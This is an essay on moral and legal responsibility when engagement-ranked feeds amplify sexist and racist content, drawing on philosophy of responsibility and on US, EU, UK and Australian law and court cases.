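A doctoral student who studies misogyny watches forty rants a day and replies to some of them to see what happens. Her activity data look just like Owen's. Stinson describes a similar problem in which a student buys *Fifty Shades of Grey* for a dissertation on kink in popular culture and then has to sort through recommendations for romance novels. The doctoral student needs the rants for work but may not want to see them in the evening. Her research would be harder if the platform demoted them for everyone, but if it treated her viewing as ordinary interest, that viewing would help spread them to strangers. A separate research mode would solve both problems, as long as the platform didn't use what she watches there to choose clips for anyone else.

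A fifteen-year-old boy might have the same viewing history as Owen and also say that he agrees with the rants. The argument about adults' freedom to choose doesn't apply to him, and protecting children for their own good is a normal part of bringing them up. His approval is also weaker evidence of what he will want later, because he is still forming his views and the feed may be influencing them. The platform should therefore stop recommending rants to him by default instead of waiting for him to find a setting. But filtering mistakes can harm teenagers too. A filter might hide a woman's account of being harassed from a girl who is going through the same thing. The platform also has to know who is fifteen, which may mean checking adults' ages.

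A forty-year-old woman searches by name for a comedian known for sexist jokes. Her request is specific and lawful, so the search should return his clips, and burying them would come close to removing them. Her search is much weaker evidence of what she wants in her feed tomorrow, because she may love his work or may just want to see one routine that a friend complained about. The platform could wait until she follows him before recommending more. If one routine mocks a real woman and viewers have started threatening her, the platform has a good reason to demote that clip even for people who search for it.

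## Who is morally responsible

Suppose a man posts a clip that mocks a woman referee by name and says women don't belong on the pitch. In a chronological feed, about 10,000 people would have seen it. The app Daniel and Owen use ranks by engagement and shows it to 100,000. One viewer in a thousand sends the referee an abusive message, so she gets 100 instead of 10. Daniel and Owen both watch the clip to the end. Neither sends her anything, but the app learns from their viewing and shows the clip to more people.

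Being responsible for the abuse can mean different things. Someone is causally responsible if what they did, or failed to do, helped bring the abuse about. They are to blame if they deserve criticism for it, which normally requires that they knew or should have known what they were doing and could have acted otherwise. They have a duty to repair if they now owe the referee something, such as an apology or compensation. They have a forward-looking responsibility if they ought to make such abuse less likely in future, whether or not the past abuse was their fault.

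One person can bear some of these without the others. Daniel contributed slightly but is hardly to blame. A new owner who buys the app a week later contributed nothing, but takes over the company's duty to repair and can change the ranking. People can also answer for different features of the same outcome, which Braham and van Hees call fragmented responsibility. The creator answers for the clip's content, the senders answer for their messages, and the company may have to answer for the size of the audience.

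### The companies' defence

Companies usually assign responsibility to users and creators. Clegg (2021), then Facebook's vice-president of global affairs, made this case in *You and the Algorithm*, which SmartCompany republished in full. Clegg compares the feed to a dinner for which one partner buys the ingredients and the other cooks. Users choose their friends, pages and groups, and the algorithm orders the resulting posts. Clegg says that many people choose sensational and polarising content over the alternatives, and that such content also circulates on messaging apps like WhatsApp and Signal, which don't rank content. Clegg also argues that Facebook has no financial reason to promote hate, because most of its revenue comes from advertisers, many of whom boycotted it in 2020 over hateful content.

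The referee's case shows how strong this defence can be. A man chose to make the clip, and 100 of its 100,000 viewers chose to send abuse. The rest saw the same clip and sent none, so the ranking can't explain why only some viewers sent abuse.

That is a good reason to blame the senders, but the company may also have done something wrong. The comparison with messaging apps shows that contempt for women would exist without ranking, which few critics deny, but not that the referee would have received the extra 90 messages without it. The dinner analogy also fits Daniel's app badly, because Facebook's feed in 2021 consisted mainly of posts from accounts users had chosen, whereas Daniel didn't choose the rants. Clegg concedes that users can't see how the algorithm works in the way the couple can see each other's choices, and he proposes better explanations and controls. Tech Policy Press' *Nick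 Clegg and Silicon Valley's Myth of the Empowered User* objects that Clegg's essay assumes that users are rational and make informed decisions.

Parts of the defence are also out of date. Clegg cited Facebook's plans to show less political content, but Meta stopped demoting it in early 2025, according to *AutoLike*. Intelligence Squared reports that Clegg, who had left Meta by then, still argued in September 2025 that the charges against social media algorithms were overblown.

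### The case against the company

Critics can argue that the company chose the ranking's objective, could foresee the effect and gained from it, and could have acted differently at a bearable cost.

The first claim is the easiest to establish, because Clegg says that Facebook's "decision makers" set the algorithm's parameters. But the company could choose engagement as a goal without choosing abuse, so its blame depends largely on what abuse it could foresee.

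Nobody at the company could have predicted this clip or this referee, but according to Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, executives can still be responsible if they should have known that failures of the same kind were probable. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) says it was "to be expected" that systems built to predict what people watch would recommend more distressing content. That is easier to say in hindsight, and distressing content need not demean anyone. But by 2021 Facebook researchers had published a model in which a recommender steers users toward problematic items. *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content* (2025) cites reviews in which 8% to 10% of recommendations posed detectable risks to users, though the risks were of many kinds. A large company today should therefore expect engagement ranking to spread some clips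 like the one about the referee. It is less clear that the company should have foreseen viewers becoming more sexist, since researchers have not established that they do.

The company could also have done otherwise. In 2018 Facebook began to favour posts from friends and family, expecting people to spend less time on the site. They spent 50 million fewer hours a day there, Clegg says, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value. It survived, so a large platform can afford a considerable loss. Demoting rants might cost far less, since engagement rose when Facebook demoted borderline nudity. A small app is less free to do this, because its users might leave for a rival that still serves the rants. Thompson recalls Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain is still responsible for the choice, but critics have to judge it against the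 options that were available.

The claim about gain is the weakest. The company earns money from the time Daniel spends watching, but might lose more if advertisers leave. Clegg reported that hate speech made up only seven or eight of every 10,000 views on Facebook. Even if Clegg is right about advertisers, a sexist joke that breaks no rule may not worry them. Blame also doesn't require a profit, since a company that carelessly spread the clip would still have been careless if it lost money. Gain matters more for the duty to repair, because a company that made money from 90,000 extra views has some reason to give up that money even if nobody there did wrong.

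### All the abuse, or only what ranking added

If the chronological feed is the right baseline, the ranking contributed to 90 of the 100 messages. The company contributed to the other ten by running a service on which the creator could find an audience. *Lecture II* (2024) similarly distinguishes passive amplification, or gathering an audience, from active amplification, or distributing content to members of that audience. The company may also share the blame for the ten messages if it should have removed the clip, but that would be a failure of moderation, not ranking.

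The company can be fully responsible for each of the 90 messages, not just a third responsible, even though each also needed a creator and a sender. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's warning against cutting responsibility up like a pie. Someone can be fully responsible for something without being solely responsible for it, and a second wrongdoer doesn't excuse the first. Kiener accepts that someone who contributed less may have a weaker obligation to explain themselves, but they still have to answer for the harm.

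Kiener also distinguishes causing part of an outcome from partly causing an outcome. The messages are separate, so we can say that the ranking contributed to some and not others. But suppose the referee could have put up with ten messages and quits after 100. The company helped to cause her whole decision, because it doesn't divide into a part that the ranking caused and a part that it didn't. If ten messages would have been enough to make her quit, the ranking made her last weeks as a referee worse but didn't cause her to quit.

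Counting clips on the app can miss some of the company's contribution to harm. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) models a recommender that never shows harmful items, so users can find them only elsewhere. The recommender can still increase harm if the items it shows change users' tastes, for example by making Daniel want rants, which he then watches on another site.

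### A bookseller's window

A bookseller notices that one customer stops whenever the window contains a book about the inferiority of women. Each evening, just before the customer walks home, the bookseller fills the window with such books, and the customer buys more of them. Nobody forces the customer to buy anything. The bookseller still seems more to blame than one who orders the same book when a customer asks for it, because the first bookseller has studied a customer's prejudice and arranged the shop around it.

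A recommender's owner can reply that nobody at the company studied Daniel. Suppose, then, that the bookseller never reads the titles and follows a rule of filling the window each night with whatever made people stop that day. The bookseller has done little wrong on the first evening, but the rule is a poor excuse after six months of contemptuous titles and complaints from the neighbours. A feed is like a separate window for each customer, which the neighbours never see, so the company has more reason than the bookseller to check for itself.

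### A company that doesn't measure

Thompson holds that ignorance excuses people only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Suppose a company's managers suspect that its app hardens boys' attitudes to women, and they cancel a study so that they can later say they didn't know. If their ignorance excused them, they would be less to blame than managers at a rival company who ran the study and found this effect. Managers who had no reason to suspect anything would have a real excuse, but those at large platforms can hardly claim that now.

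Outsiders can find it hard to tell why a company stopped a study. Carrier Management (2025) reports on court filings by American school districts alleging that Meta shut down research called Project Mercury after finding evidence of harm. In the 2020 study, which concerned mental health rather than prejudice, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta replied that it had ended the study because the method was flawed, according to The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025). LegalReader quotes Meta's spokesman Andy Stone as saying that the pilot had failed to overcome expectation effects.

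That could be a serious flaw, since people who know they have given up Facebook may report feeling better because they expected to. But a company that wanted the answer would normally fix the design and try again, and the filings allege that Meta called off further work. The cost of measuring is also a weak excuse for Daniel's app. A company that constantly runs experiments to see what brings users back could use some of them to measure how its ranking affects abuse.

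### Engineers and the problem of many hands

Even if the company is to blame, it isn't obvious which people within it are. An analyst found that people who reply come back more often. An engineer raised the weight on replies, a manager approved the change, and a safety team asked for a filter but never got the staff to build it. Thompson calls this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an organisation's actions that it is hard to say who is responsible. Blaming only the company treats everyone in it as equally guilty or equally innocent, but blaming only individuals may punish people who could not have prevented the harm.

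Thompson argues that we can often identify responsible individuals by describing the failure more precisely. No one employee caused the abuse of women online, but a particular manager may have turned down the filter. Thompson rejects the engineer's excuse that a colleague would have raised the weight if she hadn't, because every colleague could say the same and nobody would be responsible. How much blame the engineer deserves still depends on what she knew. If she saw reports of abuse double in a test and kept quiet, she is more to blame than someone who worked on making videos load faster.

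Adding up everyone's mistakes may still not account for the size of the harm. Thompson therefore wants organisations to make specific people responsible in advance for finding flaws in the organisation's design and correcting them, or at least recommending corrections. On Daniel's app, this could be an officer who must review every change to the weights for its effect on abuse. If the officer skipped the review, the referee would know whom to blame. Such overseers need independence and inside knowledge, which Thompson admits are hard to combine, because the people who know an organisation best often depend on it.

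Thompson (2014) argues in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that the American commission on the September 11 attacks weakened its proposals by deliberately avoiding blaming individuals, because reformers couldn't tell which roles to redesign. A company makes the same mistake when it reports only that "the algorithm" promoted a clip.

### When the machine has learned the rule

The app learned to show the clip to young men who like football by tracking their behaviour, without an engineer writing a rule telling it to. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that this kind of learning threatens to leave nobody responsible. Matthias holds that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a lift that learns from traffic in an office tower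 leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed.

Unlike the lift's maker, who may never see the lift again after selling it, the company runs its recommender every day, sees the results and can change the weights. It may have had no control when the app first recommended the clip, but it had some by the 50,000th recommendation. Matthias also concedes in a footnote that a maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. Similarly, the company chose to put a system it couldn't fully predict in front of millions of people.

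Other philosophers deny that there is a gap, as in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. Kiener argues that there is instead an abundance of responsibility. The argument starts with a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, but he owes the family an explanation because he caused a kind of harm that drivers have an obligation to guard against. By the same test, the company's engineers, testers and managers all owe the referee an explanation if they contributed to the abuse and had an obligation to guard against it.

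This argument is persuasive about explanations, and it supports at least some duty to repair harm without being at fault. It doesn't show that anyone is to blame, since the lorry driver isn't to blame. Kiener could be right even if some of the harm from a learning machine is nobody's fault. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, suggests that we should sometimes welcome such gaps in responsibility. That seems a poor fit for the referee's case, because the referee would bear the harm while the company escaped blame.

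### Complicity: the creator, the users and the advertiser

Someone can also share the blame for a wrong that another person commits. In *On complicity and compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2017) define complicity as a secondary contribution to someone else's wrongdoing. People who carry out a wrong together are co-principals rather than merely complicit, and bear full responsibility for it.

The creator is a principal in one wrong, humiliating the referee. He is at least complicit in the abuse if he should have expected it, and a co-principal if he arranged it with the senders. The app's rewards don't excuse him, though they may help explain what he makes. *Platform-Driven Hate Speech* (2026) cites work by Walther on how likes and other signs of approval encourage people to produce hateful content.

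For people who contribute less directly, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* turns the theory into a formula:

blame = (*R* × *B* × *C*) + (*R* × *P*)

Here *B* is how bad the main wrong is and *C* is how much the person contributed to it. *R* is how far they acted voluntarily and knew, or should have known, that they were contributing to a wrong. *P* is how far they shared the wrongdoer's purpose. The table applies this to the humiliation of the referee, with illustrative numbers and *B* = 10.

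| | Responsibility (*R*) | Contribution (*C*) | Shared purpose (*P*) | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Owen | 0.2 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.22 |
| The company | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 4.00 |

Daniel and Owen gave the app identical data, but Owen gets eleven times the blame because he approves of humiliating her. But if Owen thinks the abusive messages went too far, his *P* for those is 0, and he is no more to blame for them than Daniel. Neither is much to blame as a viewer, partly because few people realise that finishing a clip helps send it to strangers. If they learn this and keep finishing such clips, *R* rises for both.

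The company gets the most blame in the table, even though it shares none of the creator's purpose. If the company never wanted this outcome, only the second half of the formula becomes zero. The exact figures are meaningless, but the formula's structure explains how a company can be complicit in contempt that nobody there feels. If years of recommendations helped form Owen's views, the company may also share the blame for those views, without reducing Owen's share.

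A contributor can even be more to blame than the person who commits the wrong. *Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin. On Complicity and Compromise (2013)*, a blog post by georgia15, gives extracts from Lepora and Goodin's book in which Sam makes Jim shoot a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Jim does the worse thing, but Sam deserves more blame because Jim acts under duress. Likewise, a grown man who goads a frightened boy into sending the referee an abusive message may be more to blame than the boy.

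An advertiser contributes more remotely, since it pays for space on the app rather than for the clip and may not know where its advertisement appears. It becomes more blameworthy if it targets people who watch such clips, or keeps paying after someone shows it what its money supports. Advertisers also have a forward-looking responsibility, even when they deserve little blame, because they have power that Daniel lacks, as the boycott of Facebook showed.

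### What everyone can be asked to change

Banning the creator would help the referee, but another man would soon make similar clips for the same audience. Young (2005) discusses a similar problem with sweatshops in *Responsibility and Global Justice*. If activists get one factory closed, two more are likely to open elsewhere, because shoppers, retailers and contractors all keep the system going. On Young's social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to a structural injustice shares a responsibility to change it, even if they did nothing blameworthy. This responsibility is mainly forward-looking, and people can meet it only by acting together.

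The model fits the women pundits whom Daniel skips even better than it fits the referee. They lose their audience because thousands of viewers swipe in a hurry, the app learns from their swipes, and creators respond to the viewing figures. There may be no villain, but the women still lose work. Daniel can meet his share of the responsibility by joining other users in demanding better defaults. The women also share responsibility, as sweatshop workers do on Young's account, because they know the problem best. Young adds that they may need other people's support, and that sharing responsibility does not mean they are to blame.

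A company could abuse the idea of shared responsibility. Clegg ends by urging people to look in the mirror instead of blaming machines, which sounds much like that idea. But Young says people's degree of responsibility depends partly on their power to influence the process, and while Daniel can change what he watches, the company can change what millions of people see. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that Young's model leads us to downplay culpability. Young tries to prevent this by reserving blame for those who deserve it, such as factory managers who hire thugs to beat workers. The model adds to the case against the company and does not replace it.

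The state can change the rules for every company at once. Young notes that labour laws protect decent employers from being undercut by unscrupulous ones. Similarly, a common rule could let one app demote rants without losing its users to another that doesn't. A state that knows about the problem, could lawfully act and does nothing may deserve some blame. Clegg wants elected lawmakers to set the framework, but accepts that companies must make decisions in the meantime, so they can't use the lack of a law as an excuse. *Platform-Driven Hate Speech* explores taxing platforms and cites a proposal to regulate the amplification of harmful but legal content.

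Governments can misuse such power. *AutoLike* reports that Meta demoted some COVID-19 content in 2021 after pressure from the Biden administration, then loosened its policies as the Trump administration came in. A government could instead require companies to measure how their rankings affect abuse and to let independent researchers check the results. That way, the government would not have to decide which clips people see, and companies could not avoid blame by choosing not to measure these effects.

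## Who is legally liable

The referee who got 100 abusive messages could have a strong moral complaint against the company behind the app and still lose in court. In the United States, she would have to prove that the company caused an injury the law recognises. She would also have to show that her claim falls outside a federal statute that shields platforms from most claims about their users' posts. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, a regulator can act against a platform that fails to manage certain risks, even if nobody has sued.

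### Section 230 and the platform's own speech

Under Section 230, the American statute that Congress passed in 1996, no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. Judge Keenan (2025), in *M.P. v. Meta Platforms Inc*, traces the statute to a 1995 New York case in which a court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of its users' posts because Prodigy screened some of them. Congress saw such liability as a threat to the early internet.

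If the clip mocking the referee contains a damaging lie about her, Section 230 lets her sue the man who made it but generally not the app that hosts it. However, the app is protected only for information that other people provide, and it counts as a provider of anything it helps to create or develop. Its liability therefore depends largely on whether recommending the clip is just a way of displaying it or the company's own statement.

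In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks and their relatives argued that Facebook's algorithms had brought Hamas posts to receptive users. The federal appeals court in New York dismissed their claims. It held that arranging and displaying other people's posts doesn't make Facebook their creator, even when users didn't look for them. Chief Judge Katzmann disagreed in part, arguing that when Facebook suggests friends, groups and events, it is building networks of people, not just publishing.

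The Supreme Court took up the question in 2023 in *Gonzalez v. Google*, brought by the family of a woman whom Islamic State attackers killed in Paris. In a companion case about an attack on an Istanbul nightclub, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the justices held unanimously that platforms hadn't aided the attack just by hosting Islamic State material and recommending it as they recommended everything else. They then found that the *Gonzalez* claims would probably fail for the same reason and, as Insurance Journal (2025) notes, declined to address Section 230.

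A year later, *Moody v. NetChoice* concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms moderate content. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but a majority said that choosing and organising other people's speech is expressive activity protected by the First Amendment. In a footnote, the majority said it was not addressing feeds whose algorithms respond "solely to how users act online".

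The federal appeals court in Philadelphia soon used *Moody* against a platform. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), TikTok had recommended a video of a "Blackout Challenge" to a child, who tried it and died. The court reasoned that if TikTok's selection of videos is its own expression, it is also TikTok's own speech under Section 230, which protects platforms only when they publish other people's speech. The court therefore let the mother's suit continue, but did not decide whether TikTok was liable. The law professor Eric Goldman reports in *Section 230 Still Works in the Fourth Circuit (For Now)* that TikTok abandoned its appeal to the Supreme Court, so the disagreement between the appeals courts went unresolved.

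### The Charleston church killings

In June 2015, Dylann Roof, a white supremacist, murdered nine Black people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina. One of them was Reverend Clementa Pinckney, whose daughter was in the church and later sued Facebook's owner under the initials M.P.

In M.P.'s account, as Keenan sets it out, Facebook's advertising revenue depends on engagement. Divisive and racist posts get the most engagement, so the algorithm promotes them, especially to people who have shown an interest. Repeated exposure dulls people's reactions, and long exposure radicalises them. Roof joined extremist groups on Facebook and, shortly before the murders, added white supremacist symbols to his profile picture. M.P. traced the start of his radicalisation not to Facebook but to a 2012 Google search for "black on white crime", which led him to a white nationalist website.

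The Fourth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court for the region, rejected M.P.'s claims in February 2025. She had argued that Facebook's algorithm was a defective product, and the judges accepted that Section 230 doesn't block every product claim involving a website. In an earlier case about a defective item sold on Amazon, the court had rejected Amazon's Section 230 defence because the claim concerned the item, not the wording of the listing. But M.P. could not show that Facebook's algorithm was dangerous without showing that it favoured one kind of content over another. The majority compared favouring content in this way to a newspaper editor's choice of what goes on the front page.

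The comparison supports treating ranking as publishing, but it doesn't justify exempting publishers from liability, since a newspaper can be sued over its front page. Facebook's immunity comes from the statute, and the judges said that any change to it was up to Congress.

They added that the suit would have failed anyway for lack of proximate cause, the requirement that an injury be a natural and foreseeable result of what the defendant did. M.P. hadn't alleged how much time Roof spent on Facebook or how he became radicalised there.

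Judge Rushing agreed that Section 230 covered the ranking of racist posts but dissented about Facebook's suggestions of groups to join. Rushing argued that these suggestions are Facebook's own speech because Facebook writes the words "Groups You Should Join." M.P. had alleged that Facebook's recommendation tools accounted for 64% of decisions to join extremist groups on the site. Rushing thought this and other allegations were probably enough to let M.P. gather evidence on causation. The majority replied that M.P. had never claimed that Facebook recommended a particular hate group to Roof, or that he joined one because of a recommendation. It left open whether Section 230 covers such suggestions.

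Rushing's distinction would have odd results on Daniel's app. The company could be liable for suggesting that he follow a man who posts rants, a suggestion he can easily ignore, but not for playing him fifty rants in a row.

The Supreme Court refused to hear M.P.'s appeal in October 2025, which ended the suit. The refusal sets no precedent and doesn't mean that the justices agreed with the Fourth Circuit.

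### The Buffalo supermarket killings

On 14 May 2022, a white teenager drove more than 200 miles to a supermarket in a mostly Black neighbourhood of Buffalo, New York, where he killed ten Black people and wounded three other people. He believed in the Great Replacement, a conspiracy theory that white populations are being deliberately replaced. Survivors and relatives sued Meta, Google, YouTube, Reddit, Amazon and several other companies.

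They argued that the platforms had contributed both through recommendation algorithms that fed him a steady stream of racist and violent material and through deliberately addictive features that kept him online, isolated him and left him open to radicalisation. The trial judge let the cases proceed. In July 2025 an intermediate appeals court reversed that decision by three votes to two, in an opinion by Justice Lindley (*Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc*, 2025).

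Lindley's reasoning leaves people who sue over prejudice in a difficult position. If they argue that racist content turned the shooter into a killer, they are trying to hold the platforms liable as publishers, which Section 230 forbids. If they argue that addictive design turned him into one regardless of the content, they have trouble explaining the murders, because, as Lindley observed, nobody could plausibly claim that the shooter would have murdered Black people if he had become addicted to cat videos.

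The two dissenters, led by Justice Nowak, thought that the claim about design could stand by itself. They listed features such as autoplaying videos, endless feeds, notifications sent through the night and accounts that are hard to delete. A company could change most of these without reviewing any posts. The dissenters relied on *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), which concerned Snapchat's "Speed Filter". The filter displayed how fast users were travelling and had allegedly encouraged reckless driving. Section 230 didn't protect Snap, because Snap had made the filter.

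They also rejected the comparison with newspapers. Everyone who buys a newspaper gets the same front page, whereas a platform shows some users puppies and others white nationalism, and neither group knows what the other sees. This difference makes the harm harder for outsiders to notice, but it does not clearly stop the activity from being publishing, because a bookseller who recommends a different book to each customer is still selling other people's books.

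The case then went to New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, whose *Case Issue Statements* (2026) listed among the questions whether product liability law applies to social media platforms. The Knight Institute's brief, *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), proposed that platforms keep their immunity for recommendations unless they contributed to the illegality in some way beyond amplifying speech. Platforms could still be liable for harmful design decisions that are separable from publishing.

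*Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting* (Peltz, 2026) reports that the court upheld the dismissal by four votes to three on 23 November 2026. The majority rejected the claims against Meta, Google, YouTube and Reddit on causation, not Section 230, holding that the shooter's actions were so extraordinary that they broke the causal chain between the platforms' design and the deaths. The court dismissed the claims against Discord, Twitch, Amazon and the message board 4chan under Section 230, because the plaintiffs hadn't identified what was addictive about those services.

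The ruling is narrow. Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, points out that the unsigned majority opinion has only six paragraphs. A footnote limits it to cases in which the allegedly addictive features harmed the user and not the plaintiffs directly. Judge Halligan, whose vote decided the case, agreed with the three dissenters that the plaintiffs had properly alleged a wrongful, addictive design, so four of the seven judges accepted that part of the claim. Halligan also doubted that the court's older Section 230 test, based on whether a company was performing a publisher's traditional editorial functions, could settle how the law applies to modern platforms.

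Halligan thought the design was too remote from the deaths to support the families' case. The shooter had researched and planned extensively, and Halligan knew of no court that had held provocative content to be the proximate cause of a violent crime. The dissenters, led by Judge Rivera, would have let the case continue. They noted that the shooter had called himself an online "addict" in his diary.

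A lawyer for one family said the next day that they were assessing their options. An appeal to the US Supreme Court would be difficult because that court reviews questions of federal law, and the ruling for the main defendants rests on New York's law of causation.

### Whether ranking can lose both protections

Under *Moody* and *Anderson*, an argument that platforms use against state laws seems to weaken their defense against injury suits. Platforms argue that ranking is their own expression when they challenge a law that dictates what goes in their feeds, but they argue that the ranked posts are someone else's speech when an injured person sues them. If a court accepts the first argument and follows *Anderson*, the platform loses its immunity from the suit.

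Lindley thought the law protected platforms either way, and called the situation "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose". If a recommendation is publication of another person's speech, Section 230 applies, and if it is the platform's own speech, the First Amendment applies. Lindley thought both applied here, which isn't contradictory, since someone who compiles an anthology expresses a judgement by choosing the poems without having written any of them. Lindley also warned that if recommending a post made it the platform's own speech, companies could be liable for every defamatory post their algorithms recommended.

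But Section 230 protects platforms more strongly than the First Amendment does. Newspapers have First Amendment rights and still lose defamation suits. A platform that lost Section 230 would be in a similar position and might have to defend itself through a long trial. The dissenters added that if the First Amendment blocked every injury claim involving speech, nobody could sue a doctor for failing to explain the risks of an operation.

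Lindley held that the *Moody* footnote didn't apply because the plaintiffs had accused the platforms of choosing material to maximise the shooter's engagement, not of responding "solely" to what he did online. That distinction is hard to draw because recommenders usually maximise engagement by predicting it from what users do. An app that scored clips only on predicted likes, replies and watch time would come close to the case the Supreme Court left open. X's ranking would be further from it because it also penalises posts that its systems label as insults.

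Even without Section 230, an American court would be unlikely to hold a company liable just for showing rants to Daniel. The Buffalo plaintiffs conceded that the Constitution protected the racist material the shooter saw, and it protects most sexist opinion too. Tort law also does not normally treat acquiring a prejudice as an injury.

### What American courts may decide next

Two women sued Meta, partly blaming Facebook's algorithms for the loss of their villages in the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar. Three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied Section 230 to recommendations because precedent required it, but all three wrote that the court had read the statute too broadly. Two of them urged the full court to reconsider whether Section 230 should protect recommendations of content and connections. The women have asked the full court to rehear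 the case. Meta opposes the request, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*.

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit also ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon object in *section 230*, a collection of posts on the website Techdirt, that the statute's main benefit was ending weak cases early, before legal costs mounted. Early dismissal matters most to small services, which may otherwise settle or delete lawful posts to avoid a trial they would have won.

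Users who say that a platform harmed them directly have had more success. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harm to a young woman's mental health. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that Meta has asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that she was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms. The judges in the Buffalo case split over the same distinction between content and design.

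The referee's case falls between these. It is far easier to predict that a viral clip mocking someone will lead to abusive messages than that a racist feed will lead to mass murder, so she might do better on foreseeability than the Buffalo families did. But the company harmed her by spreading a clip whose content set off the abuse, not through an addictive feature, so under the Fourth Circuit's approach Section 230 would bar her claim. She could still sue the senders if she could identify them and their messages were unlawful threats or harassment.

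### The European Union's duties on large platforms

The European Union (EU) also limits platforms' liability for what users post. A hosting service isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about. In a 2021 copyright case, the EU's Court of Justice held that recommending videos automatically doesn't by itself give a platform that knowledge. But the Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023, adds duties that apply whether or not a platform is liable for a particular post.

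Article 27 requires platforms, except small firms, to explain in plain language the main criteria their recommenders use and why some count for more than others. Daniel could learn from this that replies matter, though the company needn't publish its weights.

The strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, they must assess the systemic risks arising from their design, including their recommenders, at least once a year. These risks include the spread of illegal content and "actual or foreseeable negative effects" on human dignity, non-discrimination and public debate, or in relation to gender-based violence. Under Article 35, they must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find. These measures can include changing the recommender. Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of each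 recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour.

The duty to assess risks can cover lawful sexist content. A company that found in tests that its app was filling teenage boys' feeds with contempt for women would have to consider the effect on women's rights, even if every clip was legal. It might demote the clips, limit how many appear in a row or change how much replies count in the ranking. It wouldn't have to remove them, and it would have to take freedom of expression into account.

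Article 38 would help Daniel less. He would have to choose the unprofiled feed, and if that feed showed posts from accounts he follows, it would still include any rants those accounts posted. Companies can also make the choice hard to keep. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to stop returning Dutch Facebook and Instagram users to the profiled feed after they chose another one. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom brought the case, and Meta said it would appeal.

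The European Commission enforces the duties on the largest platforms and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Its first fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers, not the recommender. In January 2026 the Commission widened its investigation of X to cover the company's move to a Grok-based recommender. In February it preliminarily found that TikTok's design, including its highly personalised recommender, broke the Act by encouraging compulsive use. None of these decisions held that a recommender had unlawfully amplified sexism or racism.

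The Act also lets users seek compensation for losses caused by a breach of its duties. The referee could claim if she used the app, but would again have to prove causation.

### British duties and British advice

The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 gives platforms duties that the communications regulator, Ofcom, can enforce with fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Since March 2025, platforms have had to assess and reduce the risk that users will encounter illegal content, including threats, harassment and stirring up racial hatred. In England and Wales, the offences of stirring up hatred cover race, religion and sexual orientation but not sex, so the duty applies more readily to some racist material than to its sexist equivalent.

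Parliament dropped a plan to impose similar duties over content that is legal but harmful to adults. Instead, once Ofcom has put the largest services on a register, they will have to offer adults optional tools to see less content that abuses people because of characteristics such as race or sex.

Children get more protection. Since July 2025, platforms that children are likely to use have had to protect them from content that is abusive about, or incites hatred against, people because of their race, religion, sex or certain other characteristics. In its code of practice, Ofcom recommends that riskier services keep such content out of children's recommended feeds or make it much less prominent there, though companies may meet the legal duty in other ways. A fifteen-year-old with Owen's tastes should therefore get fewer rants, whatever he says he wants, if the clips are abusive enough to qualify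 and the company knows his age.

In November 2025 Ofcom also published guidance on the safety of women and girls. Parts of it restate binding duties, but the rest is voluntary good practice. Ofcom encourages platforms to promote varied content and perspectives through their recommenders, so that users don't end up in "toxic echo chambers". It also suggests prompting users to reconsider before they post abuse and stopping those who promote misogyny from earning money through the platform. Ignoring the advice on diversification is not in itself illegal.

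Ofcom said it would report in summer 2027 on what individual companies had done, and that it might ask the government for stronger law if they fell short. Platforms have meanwhile added some controls of their own. In December 2025 Instagram began letting American users view and edit the topics its recommender had inferred they liked. This helps users who look for it, but Ofcom has in mind diversification by default. Instagram didn't present the feature as a response to British guidance.

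### Australia's regulator and royal commission

Australia's eSafety Commissioner can order platforms to remove serious abuse aimed at an individual adult, which might help the referee but wouldn't cover a general rant about women. Since 2024 the government has also asked companies, through its Basic Online Safety Expectations, to build safety into their recommenders. The Commissioner can't fine a company for failing to meet these expectations, but can require a report and penalise a company that doesn't provide one. Since December 2025 major platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts, which keeps children out of personalised feeds but doesn't change what the feeds contain.

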